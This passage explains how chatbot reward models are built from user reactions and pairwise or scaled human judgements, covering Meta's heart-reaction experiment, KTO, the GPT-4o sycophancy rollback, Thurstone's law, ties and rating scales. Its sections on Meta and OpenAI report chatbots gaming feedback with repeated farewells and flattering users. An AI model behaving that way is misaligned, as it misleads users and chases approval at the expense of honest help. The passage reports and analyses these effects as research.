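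Wang and colleagues simulated such signals on three public datasets. On one, UltraFeedback, a reward model that treated silence as dislike explained 15% of the variation in the true labels. Their corrected loss, which estimates the chance that each silent user was satisfied, raised that share to 52%. The correction helped most when reactions were rare. The gap between the two methods was about 65 percentage points when 10% of satisfied users reacted, and 10 points when 90% did.

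But we can't justify this correction from the clicks alone. If 10% of people copy a response, perhaps 20% liked it and half of those copied it, or perhaps 50% liked it and a fifth of those copied it. Swapping the two factors leaves the likelihood of the data unchanged. Wang and colleagues prove that their loss is unbiased if the estimated chances are correct, but we can't check this from real clicks alone.

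### What Meta learned from heart reactions

Meta tested a signal of this kind on its assistant, Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used "Love" reactions, which users give by holding down on a message and choosing a heart. They preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts better predicted whether new users stayed. A 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

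Han and colleagues trained a reward model, P[Love], to predict the chance that a message receives a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages received one, but they raised the share to 10% in their training set of one million examples. Raising the share multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111 for every response, so it should not change which responses rank highest. They labeled messages without a heart 0, although users had not reacted to most of these at all.

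Han and colleagues used P[Love] to score ten successive chat models' answers to the same 10,000 prompts. None of the models had been trained to earn heart reactions. The average scores closely predicted changes in the rate of heart reactions in live tests, with a correlation of 0.95.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot. All three used the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for P[Love], and each received at least a million live prompts.

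| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Its 95% interval runs from 19% to 37%, and the smaller gain's runs from just under 1% to 19%. Both versions became less helpful and violated safety rules more often. Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary.

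P[Love] also gave low scores to some valid refusals. People seldom give a heart to a chatbot's refusal, even when the refusal is right. Filtering such examples out of the training data helped only slightly, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the problem.

People often use a heart to close a conversation, and training messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive version learned to end conversations with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", and it said goodbye repeatedly when a user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

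The product formula explains how this can happen. A response can earn more hearts because more people like it, or because more of those who like it react. A farewell probably prompts more of them to react. The correlation of 0.95 doesn't rule this out, because the live heart rate mixes the same two effects. Some of the improvement may still have been real, since the new versions were more cheerful and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people may value a warmer tone. But P[Love] was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

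### Can volume make up for the missing comparison?

Each thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart usually belongs to a different conversation, so the data usually don't show how the same person would compare two answers to the same request. A reward model trained on these ratings has to separate the effect of the response from the effects of the question and the earlier conversation.

Han and colleagues measured how much this reduces a reward model's accuracy in a controlled experiment. They took a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators had chosen between pairs of responses, kept one response at random from each pair, and labeled it 1 if the annotator had chosen it and 0 if not. They trained one reward model on these separate labels and another on the original pairs. The first was only 3% less accurate at predicting which of two new responses annotators would prefer, and the gap became marginal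 above 100,000 samples.

A short calculation shows why volume can help here. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a response $y$ has the label 1 is its average chance of beating a rival $y'$:

$$P(1 \mid x, y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\big].$$

This chance rises with $r(x,y)$, so a model that learns to predict the labels accurately also learns to order responses correctly. Each separate label carries less information than a pair, but the experiment shows that having more labels can make up for this when the test is ordering responses. It didn't test whether the rewards had the right size, because accuracy only measures how often the model picks the winning response.

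The experiment also doesn't measure bias in who reacts, because the annotators judged every pair. About half of their labels were positive, compared with one message in a thousand for real hearts. When people can choose whether to react, more data may not help. Suppose 80% of people like a useful answer and 1% of those give it a heart, while 60% like an affectionate farewell and 2% of those give it a heart. If each is shown 100,000 times, the useful answer gets about 800 hearts and the farewell about 1,200, so more data would only make us more confident in the wrong conclusion that more people like the farewell.

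### Training directly on good and bad labels

Developers can also train a chatbot on separate labels without a reward model. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory says that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

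The method starts with an implied reward, which measures how much more likely training has made a response:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} .$$

It compares this with a reference point $z_0$, the average implied reward over the responses that the model itself would give. The loss for one example is

$$\begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if the label is good,}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\big) & \text{if the label is bad.}\end{cases}$$

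Training lowers the loss by pushing good responses above the reference point $z_0$ and bad ones below it. Because $z_0$ provides the comparison that the rejected response provides in DPO, no second response is necessary. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate when one kind of label is much more common than the other.

Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into one good and one bad example, and found that their method matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. It still matched DPO after they removed up to 90% of the good examples. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the method to language models that refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word. *SLIME* (2026) also describes the method as able to match or exceed DPO without paired data.

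The method's loss weights each example's gradient in proportion to $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is 0.25 at the reference point but only 0.018 when $\beta(r_\theta - z_0)$ is 4 or −4. DPO gives a weight of 0.98 to a pair that the model ranks wrongly by 4. A thumbs-down on a response that the model strongly favors therefore has little effect in this method, whether the label is accidental or correct.

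None of this corrects for users reacting selectively. The weight $\lambda_D$ is the same for every good example, so it can balance 1,000 thumbs-up against 10,000 thumbs-down, but it cannot recover the missing feedback from satisfied users who never clicked.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28 because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

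OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It says the signal is often useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". OpenAI's "early assessment", however, was that this and other changes, including ones to memory and fresher data, may have combined to contribute to the sycophancy. It believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses, likely amplifying the shift we saw".

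In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI did not attribute the problem to having only two categories in either explanation. If people reward agreement, they could do so on a ten-point scale too. OpenAI also did not report a test that removed only the thumbs signal, so the size of that signal's contribution is unknown.

OpenAI's pre-release checks had a similar weakness. The company tried the update on a small number of users and looked at measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong. If users favor agreeable answers, a test based on their reactions is unlikely to expose a model that is too agreeable.

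Nie and colleagues later decided against using thumbs directly as a reward in reinforcement learning. Their model of thumbs-up reactions largely matched their main reward model on which chatbot versions were better, but they expected training to exploit the thumbs-up model's biases. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and waited for the final answer, so the model scored long answers higher than questions. Many thumbs-up came at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The model also gave too much weight to how satisfied users had seemed earlier. Meta kept thumbs in a smaller role, as one of the scores for ranking candidate responses. The chatbot was then trained to imitate the best ones. The main reward came from trained annotators who chose between two responses.

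## How can pairwise choices reveal how much better one response is?

Annotators who choose between two responses, as Meta's did, record only which one they prefer. Yet reward models trained on these choices give responses numerical scores, and the gaps between scores affect what the chatbot learns. Information about how much better one response is comes from inconsistency in the choices. When many people compare the same two responses, or one person compares them many times, the choices rarely all agree, and they split more evenly when the responses are closer in quality.

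### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone used this pattern to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting samples or children's drawings.

His argument starts from the fact that a judge's impression of the same sample varies. A page of handwriting may seem a little better than usual on one occasion and a little worse on another. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the average impressions of two samples, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ their standard deviations. In each comparison, the judge forms an impression of both samples and picks the one that seems better at that moment. The difference between the two impressions has average $S_1-S_2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$, where $r$ is the correlation between the impressions. As the size of the average difference grows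 relative to this standard deviation, the choices go from a fairly even split to nearly unanimous.

We can also work backwards, from the choices to the difference. Let $p$ be the share of choices that go to sample 1, and let $x_{12}=\Phi^{-1}(p)$ be the number of standard deviations above zero at which the average difference must lie to produce that share. Then

$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

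Thurstone defined the mental scale as the spacing of samples that makes the impressions of any one sample normally distributed. He did not claim to know beforehand that impressions follow a normal distribution. This definition can be tested, because the same spacing must also make the impressions of all the other samples normal. A companion article, *Three Psychophysical Laws*, explains that the law uses proportions of similar judgements, not correct ones.

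The full equation has too many unknowns to solve. Each pair of samples supplies one observed proportion, but it may also have its own correlation, so collecting more pairs never helps enough. Thurstone therefore described five cases with different simplifying assumptions. In the simplest, Case V, all samples have the same standard deviation and the impressions are uncorrelated. With that standard deviation as the unit,

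$$S_1 - S_2 = \sqrt{2}\,x_{12}.$$

In the burn example, Case V recovers the sizes of the utility gaps, which the pairwise wins alone did not show. Our wavering judge, whose impressions have a standard deviation of 0.1, would choose C over B about 74% of the time and D over C about 95.5% of the time. The formula converts these rates into gaps of 0.9 and 2.4 standard deviations. In units of utility, these are 0.09 and 0.24, which match the true gaps.

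### From a choice rate to a reward gap

The Bradley-Terry model uses the same logic with a different curve. If $\Delta$ is the difference in rewards, the better response wins with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. The odds of that choice are $p/(1-p) = e^{\Delta}$, so

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A response that wins 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1, so its reward is higher by log 3, or 1.10. The two models use different units, so the last two columns below show each gap divided by the same model's gap at 75%.

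| Choice rate | Bradley-Terry gap | Thurstone gap (Case V) | Bradley-Terry, relative to 75% | Thurstone, relative to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.33 | 2.68 | 2.44 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.29 | 4.18 | 3.45 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 4.37 | 6.29 | 4.58 |

Models that assume logistic noise and models that assume normal noise nearly agree on close calls but diverge when choices are almost unanimous. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model from a more general model of uncertain quality by assuming that the noise in the quality difference is logistic. Because a logistic distribution has heavier tails than a normal one, the quality gap must be larger under Bradley-Terry before people rarely choose the worse response.

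It is hard to tell from choices which curve is right. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, adding the two reward gaps gives a prediction that A beats C 90% of the time under Bradley-Terry and 91% under Thurstone's model. If both rates are 95% instead, Bradley-Terry predicts that C beats A once in 362 choices, and Thurstone's model about once in 2,000. Telling the models apart would take a thousand or more choices on this very easy comparison. The size of a large reward gap therefore depends partly on which formula the developer picked.

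### The zero point and the unit

Zhao proved that adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt leaves the predicted choice rates unchanged. Other changes to the rewards alter these rates. For example, doubling every reward raises a predicted choice rate of 75% to 90%, and cubing the rewards keeps their order but changes the ratios of the gaps between them. So if the model is right, choice rates completely determine the gaps.

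The unit of those gaps comes from the noise. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, write both models in one form:

$$P(j \text{ beats } k) = F\!\left(\frac{w_j - w_k}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the qualities of the items, $\sigma$ is the amount of noise, and $F$ is the normal or the logistic curve. Doubling the qualities and the noise together leaves every choice rate the same. Reward models set $\sigma$ to 1, so one unit of reward is the gap at which people choose the better response 73% of the time. This is a unit of consistency, and a consistent preference need not be an important one, an objection that a later section examines.

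The comparisons also have to connect the items. If annotators compare A with B and C with D but never compare across these pairs, we can add 10 to the rewards of both C and D without changing any prediction. Some ways of connecting items give more precise estimates than others. In a chain, where annotators compare A with B, B with C and so on, the gap between the two ends is a sum of many estimated gaps, so their errors accumulate. Shah and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of choices, the worst-case squared error grows with the square of the number of items when annotators compare all pairs equally often, and at least as fast as the cube when they compare items in a chain. In their experiments with online workers, who compared circle sizes, people's ages and distances between cities, the chain also did worst and the all-pairs design did best.

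### When consistency is a poor guide to distance

A judge who is perfectly consistent chooses the better response 100% of the time, whether the gap between the responses is 0.09 or 0.65. The formula then gives an infinite reward gap in both cases, so her choices show only which response is better. In training, widening the reward gap always lowers the loss a little further. Zhao notes that DPO can therefore keep widening the gap when the labels are nearly consistent, and that some methods aim for a finite gap instead. The developer chooses that target, so it gives no information about the judge.

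Small samples can be unanimous by chance. With a reward gap of 3, the better response wins all 20 of 20 choices 38% of the time, and with a gap of 5 it does so 87% of the time. Winning all 20 is therefore weak evidence about which gap is the true one.

Another problem arises when some items are harder to judge than others. Thurstone, in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, imagined three handwriting samples on which judges agree to different degrees. Let the standard deviations of their impressions be 1 for A, 1.5 for B and 2.25 for C, and let B be 1 unit better than A and C be 1.5 units better than B. Judges then choose B over A 71% of the time, and C over B also 71% of the time, because the larger gap comes with more noise. Anyone who assumed equal noise would conclude that the two gaps are equal. (The article prints the ratio of the gaps as 2/3, but its own standard deviations imply 3/2.)

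Something similar probably happens with chatbots. Readers might choose a corrected fact over the original 95% of the time and an improved poem only 70% of the time, even if they value both improvements equally.

Noise that affects both responses makes choices more consistent. A judge in a generous mood thinks better of both responses, and the effect cancels when she compares them. If the true gap is one standard deviation, she picks the better response 76% of the time when her impressions are uncorrelated and 84% of the time when their correlation is 0.5.

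Researchers can correct for differences between annotators if each annotator judges many pairs. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes versions of both models in which annotator $u$ has a precision $\gamma_u$. In the Bradley-Terry version,

$$P(u \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \sigma\big(\gamma_u(s_i - s_j)\big),$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the items' scores and $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the logistic function. With a gap of 1, an annotator with a precision of 3 picks the better item 95% of the time, and one with a precision of 0.5 only 62% of the time. Fitting the model estimates scores and precisions together and gives erratic annotators less influence.

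We can't estimate a separate precision for every pair from choice rates alone, because each rate depends only on precision multiplied by gap. A gap of 1 with a precision of 2 produces the same choice rate as a gap of 2 with a precision of 1. Separating precision from gap requires an assumption about which pairs are hard to judge, or another kind of data.

### One label per pair

Measuring a choice rate directly takes many labels. According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026), if one chatbot wins 56% of comparisons against another, it would take about 730 judgements to have a 90% chance of detecting any difference between them. Most preference datasets contain only one label for each pair of responses, so the observed choice rate for a pair is either 0% or 100%.

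The reward model has to combine evidence from similar pairs. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) describes this as a regression. Each prompt and response has an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and the model learns a function that turns embeddings into rewards. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs of answers to medical questions, and the answers in each pair differ mainly in that one includes a warning. Annotators judge each pair only once, and they choose the answer with the warning in 750 of them. A model that treats these pairs alike minimizes its loss by giving the answer with the warning 1.10 more reward than the other.

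But the other 250 choices could have several causes. Annotators may have wavered, as Thurstone's argument requires. The warning may have been out of place in 250 of the questions. Or a quarter of the annotators may dislike warnings and reject them every time. A model that can't distinguish these cases learns 1.10 in all of them. Thurstone thought it safe to treat a group like a single wavering judge unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements" of a sample.

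A very flexible model can make the opposite mistake and overstate how much better one response is. If it memorizes each label instead of combining labels from similar pairs, it fits each choice as if it were unanimous, and its reward gaps keep growing.

### Choosing compared with scoring

Shah and colleagues compared scores with pairwise choices in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Asking for scores might seem better, since a choice can be derived from two scores but not the reverse. Each experiment randomly assigned 100 workers either to give a number for every item or to choose the item with the higher value in each pair.

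To compare the versions, Shah and colleagues turned the numbers into choices by comparing each worker's consecutive answers, counting equal answers as half an error. Two of the seven tasks, taglines and search results, had no correct answers, so "error" there means how often workers disagreed with each other.

| Task | Error when choosing | Error when scoring | Median time, choosing | Median time, scoring |
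|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of product taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

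Choosing produced fewer errors than scoring in six of the seven tasks. The exception was taglines, probably the task most like judging a chatbot's writing. But the difference there is small, and *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), an earlier report on the experiments, gives error rates of 29% for choosing and 31% for scoring. Choosing was faster in every task, but one choice replaces two scores, which may explain much of the time saved.

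Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't choose between two items by privately scoring both and comparing the scores. If they did, scoring would be at least as good as choosing, because choices calculated from scores can't be more informative than the scores themselves. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which says that no calculation can add information to data. A person who gives scores has to turn each impression into a number and use the numbers consistently across items, and both steps can add noise. Choosing directly avoids these steps, so direct choices are a different measurement from choices calculated from scores, and either could be noisier.

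When two responses are about equally good and the noise is normally distributed, a choice between them keeps 64% of the information in the perceived difference. A choice is therefore more informative than a reported difference if choosing reduces the variance of the noise by more than 36%.

Shah and colleagues also estimated the actual values, not just their order, from the answers of five workers at a time. For distances between cities, choices gave a mean squared error of 0.168 and scores gave 0.330. For piano notes, the errors were 0.444 and 0.508. For spelling mistakes, they were nearly equal, at 0.358 and 0.350. So choices can be about as accurate as scores for estimating sizes, or more accurate. But the researchers had to supply the unit by rescaling the true values so that the largest was 1 and setting 1 as the limit in their model.

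### Ties

Thurstone's law does not allow "equal" as an answer, but many interfaces do. *TODO* (2024) reports that 29.4% of comparisons in a public Chatbot Arena dataset are ties. The Bradley-Terry loss needs a winner and a loser, so developers who use it must drop or relabel ties.

Dropping ties can make a weak preference look strong. Suppose 100 people compare two responses, and 10 prefer the first, 5 prefer the second and 85 see no difference. Without the ties, the first response wins 67% of the time, just as it would if 67 people had preferred it and 33 had preferred the other.

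Two extensions of the Bradley-Terry model keep the ties. In the Rao-Kupper model, people declare a tie when the difference they perceive is smaller than a threshold $\alpha$:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(\Delta-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{loss}) = \sigma(-\Delta-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(\text{win}) - P(\text{loss}).$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.62, equally good responses tie 30% of the time, and responses with a gap of 1 tie 24% of the time. Dropping the ties leaves the better response with 78% of the remaining choices, which the ordinary formula converts to a gap of 1.28. Larger gaps grow by a similar proportion, so dropping ties mainly changes the unit of measurement. But it distorts the gaps if people declare ties more readily on some prompts than on others. In the Davidson model, the ratio of wins to losses is still $e^{\Delta}$, so dropping ties does not bias the gap, but it discards evidence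 that the responses are close.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) builds both models into DPO, so that a win widens the reward gap between two responses and a tie narrows it. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) finds benefits from including ties when training reward models, but leaves datasets with human-labeled ties to future work.

Researchers disagree about what ties mean. Lee found that ties concentrate among closely matched chatbots, where people's other choices split nearly evenly. Counting the ties also made the estimated preferences weaker, so dropping them overstates how strongly people prefer one chatbot to another. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, analyzed three arena datasets in which 30% to 40% of comparisons were ties. In the largest, with 106,000 comparisons, they found almost no relation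 between how close two chatbots' ratings were and how often they tied. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. Rating systems normally move two chatbots' ratings closer together after a tie, and skipping this step made predictions roughly 1% to 3% more accurate.

Both findings are about chatbots, while a reward model scores individual responses. If a strong and a weak chatbot both answer an easy question correctly, the tie is weak evidence about which chatbot is better but good evidence that the two answers are equally good. The results of Tang and colleagues therefore don't justify dropping ties when training a reward model. A tie button is the simplest form of graded comparison, which a later section covers.

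### Do the assumptions hold for language models?

Thurstone's model and the Bradley-Terry model both give each response a single number. The weakest testable consequence is weak stochastic transitivity, which means that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. People can violate this when different qualities decide different comparisons. They might prefer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it is shorter. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists such cycles among the ways human preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model.

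The gaps between rewards also have to add up. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model requires A to beat C 90% of the time. If A actually beats C only 75% of the time, the order is still consistent, but no set of rewards fits all three rates. Singh and Davidov (2026) write in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that researchers rarely check this stronger condition and that violations are common.

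Whether allowing cycles improves a model's predictions depends on the subject. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) compares Bradley-Terry with a model that allows cycles. For the video game StarCraft II, the model with cycles predicted 76.6% of winners and Bradley-Terry 71.3%. For tennis, Bradley-Terry was slightly better, at 65.8% against 65.2%.

A single score per item also seems insufficient to predict the choices language models make. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) had open models choose between every pair of items in four datasets, covering populations, half-lives, jokes and moral dilemmas. Several orderings together predicted the choices better than any single one. This is a concern when developers use language models to label preference pairs, but it is only indirect evidence about people who compare chatbot responses.

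Ordinary preference datasets can't show whether people's choices are transitive, because one label per pair is too little data. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that failing to find a violation is not evidence that transitivity holds. Toyoda's test therefore assumes that transitivity fails unless the data show otherwise. Simulations of the test used 100 to 900 choices per pair.

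If the assumptions fail, a reward model still produces numbers. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that training finds the rewards whose predicted choice rates are closest to the real ones, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. The result depends on which pairs the developer collects. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward. If the dataset contains no comparisons of A with C, the model gives A a reward 2.2 higher than C's and predicts that A beats C 90% of the time, although A actually wins only 25% of the time.

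Even a perfect fit does not guarantee that rewards measure quality. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model fits whenever the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come from two independent sources. For example, a developer might label every response from a strong model as chosen and every response from a weak model as rejected. The reward of a response is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the strong model is to write it than the weak one. Nobody has compared the responses, so the differences in reward don't measure how strongly anyone prefers one response to another.

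The formula can also produce wrong estimates when the judge is always truthful. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, trained a small language model to predict what would happen when a simulated robot arm pushed a cube. Its predicted probabilities of an accident were off by only 2.4 percentage points on average. They then trained it further with the Bradley-Terry loss, using a judge that picked whichever of two possible outcomes was closer to what really happened. This moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the same situation, because an outcome can win by resembling the real one. More comparisons did not help, since the distorted probabilities minimized the loss. When Shi and colleagues instead used a loss that accounted for the judge's rule,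 the model learned from the same choices and put at most 1.4 percentage points on such outcomes, so the choices themselves were not at fault. The study covered a single simulated task and concerned probabilities instead of preferences.

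## How many points should a rating scale have?

People can also rate each response separately instead of choosing between two, which requires deciding how many points the scale should have. In theory, extra points help until each category is about as narrow as the judge's own noise, but this assumes that people use every point as intended, and they often don't. Psychologists have tested rating scales since the 1920s and mostly agree that two or three points are too few and that gains are small after about seven. They disagree about whether longer scales are slightly better or slightly worse.

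### Two positions in psychology

In one group of studies, reliability levels off or falls beyond a certain number of options. Yang and colleagues trace this finding to P. M. Symonds in 1924 and A. W. Bendig in 1954, who found that reliability rose from two options to seven and then stopped rising. Preston and Colman reported in 2000 that seven to ten options worked best, and that reliability was lower with fewer than five or more than ten. In 2019 Simms and colleagues saw no improvement beyond seven points, even when people marked a position on a continuous line.

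An influential review by Cox explained why longer scales might not help. As van Bebber and colleagues summarize it, extra options let people report finer differences, but options that people can't tell apart only add random error. Cox concluded that no single number of options suits every purpose, but that two or three convey too little and more than nine are not worthwhile.

The other group of studies finds that reliability keeps rising slowly as options are added. In 1939 Champney and Marshall saw clear gains up to 12 options and small gains up to 30, after which reliability declined slightly. In 1960 Garner compared seven scales with 4 to 20 options and found that more options generally improved precision. In 2018 Sung and Wu found that a continuous line measured career interests more reliably than a five-point scale.

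Both positions describe gains that shrink quickly as points are added. They disagree about a small effect among scales with many points, which is sensitive to how researchers analyze the answers. Yang and colleagues point out that Simms and colleagues divided their continuous line into equal segments before estimating reliability. This removed some of the resolution they were trying to test.

Gries, Berry and colleagues (2018), in *Literature review to assemble the evidence for response scales*, screened 6,713 abstracts on questionnaires for patients and found no consensus on the best type of scale. However, the evidence suggested that five or six labeled options are more informative than fewer.

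### A simulation of ideal raters

Yang and colleagues tried to resolve the dispute by analyzing short, long and continuous scales with the same statistical model. They started with simulated people, each with a true level of some trait. For every question, the simulated person marked a position on a line, and the program then rounded it to one of 3 to 20 equally wide categories. With 200 people, the reliabilities were:

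| Questions | 3 points | 5 points | 7 points | 9 points | 20 points | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.810 | 0.840 | 0.848 | 0.851 | 0.855 | 0.856 |
| 21 | 0.904 | 0.922 | 0.926 | 0.928 | 0.930 | 0.931 |
| 61 | 0.967 | 0.974 | 0.975 | 0.976 | 0.977 | 0.977 |

Asking more questions helped more than adding points. A test with 21 three-point questions was more reliable than one with 11 continuous questions.

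Asking more questions can make up for a coarse scale. If $\rho$ is the reliability, the ratio of real variance to error variance is $\rho/(1-\rho)$, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of questions. For 11 questions, this ratio is 4.26 on the three-point scale, 5.58 on the seven-point scale and 5.94 on the continuous scale. Matching the continuous scale would therefore take about 40% more questions on the three-point scale, but only about 7% more on the seven-point scale.

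The simulation could not have shown a real decline on longer scales, because rounding an answer can't add information and the simulated people never found a 20-point scale confusing. The table therefore shows how much people could gain from extra points if they used them perfectly.

### A test with students

Yang and colleagues then tested ten formats on 3,434 junior high school students in Taiwan. The students answered 60 questions about their career interests, ten for each of six types, such as artistic or social. They showed how much they liked each activity by moving an icon along a scale. These are the average reliabilities across the six types:

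| Format | Average reliability |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.72 |
| 7 points | 0.80 |
| 9 points | 0.83 |
| 10 points | 0.83 |
| 11 points | 0.83 |
| 12 points | 0.82 |
| 13 points | 0.81 |
| 20 points | 0.83 |
| 101 points | 0.87 |
| Continuous line | 0.88 |

To find where the gains slowed, Yang and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the results for 5 to 20 points. The lines met at 7.6 points, with a standard error of 0.3. In the table, average reliability rises by 0.04 per point between 5 and 7 points, then stays near 0.83 from 9 to 20. The fitted lines meet where they do because a line through the 5- and 7-point averages reaches 0.83 at about 7.6 points.

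The estimate therefore depends heavily on the five- and seven-point results, which came from one group of 371 students. Yang and colleagues did not test six or eight points, and they warn that the slowdown could occur at a different number of points in other settings.

The gains were also much larger than in the simulation. Going from five points to seven raised the students' reliability by 0.08, compared with 0.008 for simulated people answering 11 questions. Going from 20 points to a continuous line raised it by 0.05, compared with 0.001. Rounding alone can't explain gains this large if students behave like the simulated people. Yang and colleagues suggest that having to pick a category makes the decision itself noisier, and that a continuous line avoids this. But the study's design allows other explanations.

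One is that the groups differed. Yang and colleagues assigned whole classrooms to formats, not individual students, and reliability depends on how much the people in a group differ. Classrooms with more varied interests would produce higher reliability on any scale. To connect the groups, neighboring ones shared a format, and tests found no significant difference in the spread of answers on the shared formats. Still, no student used both the five-point scale and the continuous line, so comparing them means going through all eight groups. (The listed group sizes add up to 3,866 instead of 3,434, so the counts are not fully consistent.)

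Repetition may also have affected the results. Most students answered the same questions in two formats during one session, but the first group, the one that used the five- and seven-point scales, answered them in three, for a total of 180 answers. Remembering earlier answers could make later ones more consistent, while fatigue could make them more careless.

Finally, Yang and colleagues used a model to estimate reliability, rather than measuring how well two sets of answers agreed. They calculated it from the variance of the students' estimated interests and the error variance that the model predicts. If a student moves nearly every icon toward "like" regardless of the question, the model estimates that the student has strong interests. Yang and colleagues did not examine such habits.

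### Response styles

A response style is a tendency to prefer certain parts of a scale regardless of the question. Some people favor the extremes, some stay near the middle, and some agree with almost everything. A response style can raise reliability because it is consistent, but it doesn't bring the scores any closer to what researchers want to measure.

Suppose the real differences between people have a variance of 1. On a short scale, response styles add a variance of 0.2 and random error adds 1.0. A longer scale reduces the random error to 0.8 but gives styles more room, so they add 0.6. If styles are unrelated to the real differences, then:

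| | Short scale | Long scale |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, counting styles as real differences | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation between scores and real differences | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The longer scale looks clearly more reliable but is slightly less accurate. The psychologist Lee Cronbach warned that this could happen, according to van Bebber and colleagues.

In *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales*, Kutscher and Eid (2024) looked for these effects in the answers of 6,836 online workers. Participants rated eight statements about their well-being, such as "I lead a purposeful and meaningful life", on a randomly assigned scale with 4, 6 or 11 points. A statistical model sorted people by how they used the scale and estimated their well-being after adjusting for those differences.

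| Points | Ordinary reliability | Reliability after modeling styles | People using the scale roughly as intended | Correlation of well-being with self-esteem |
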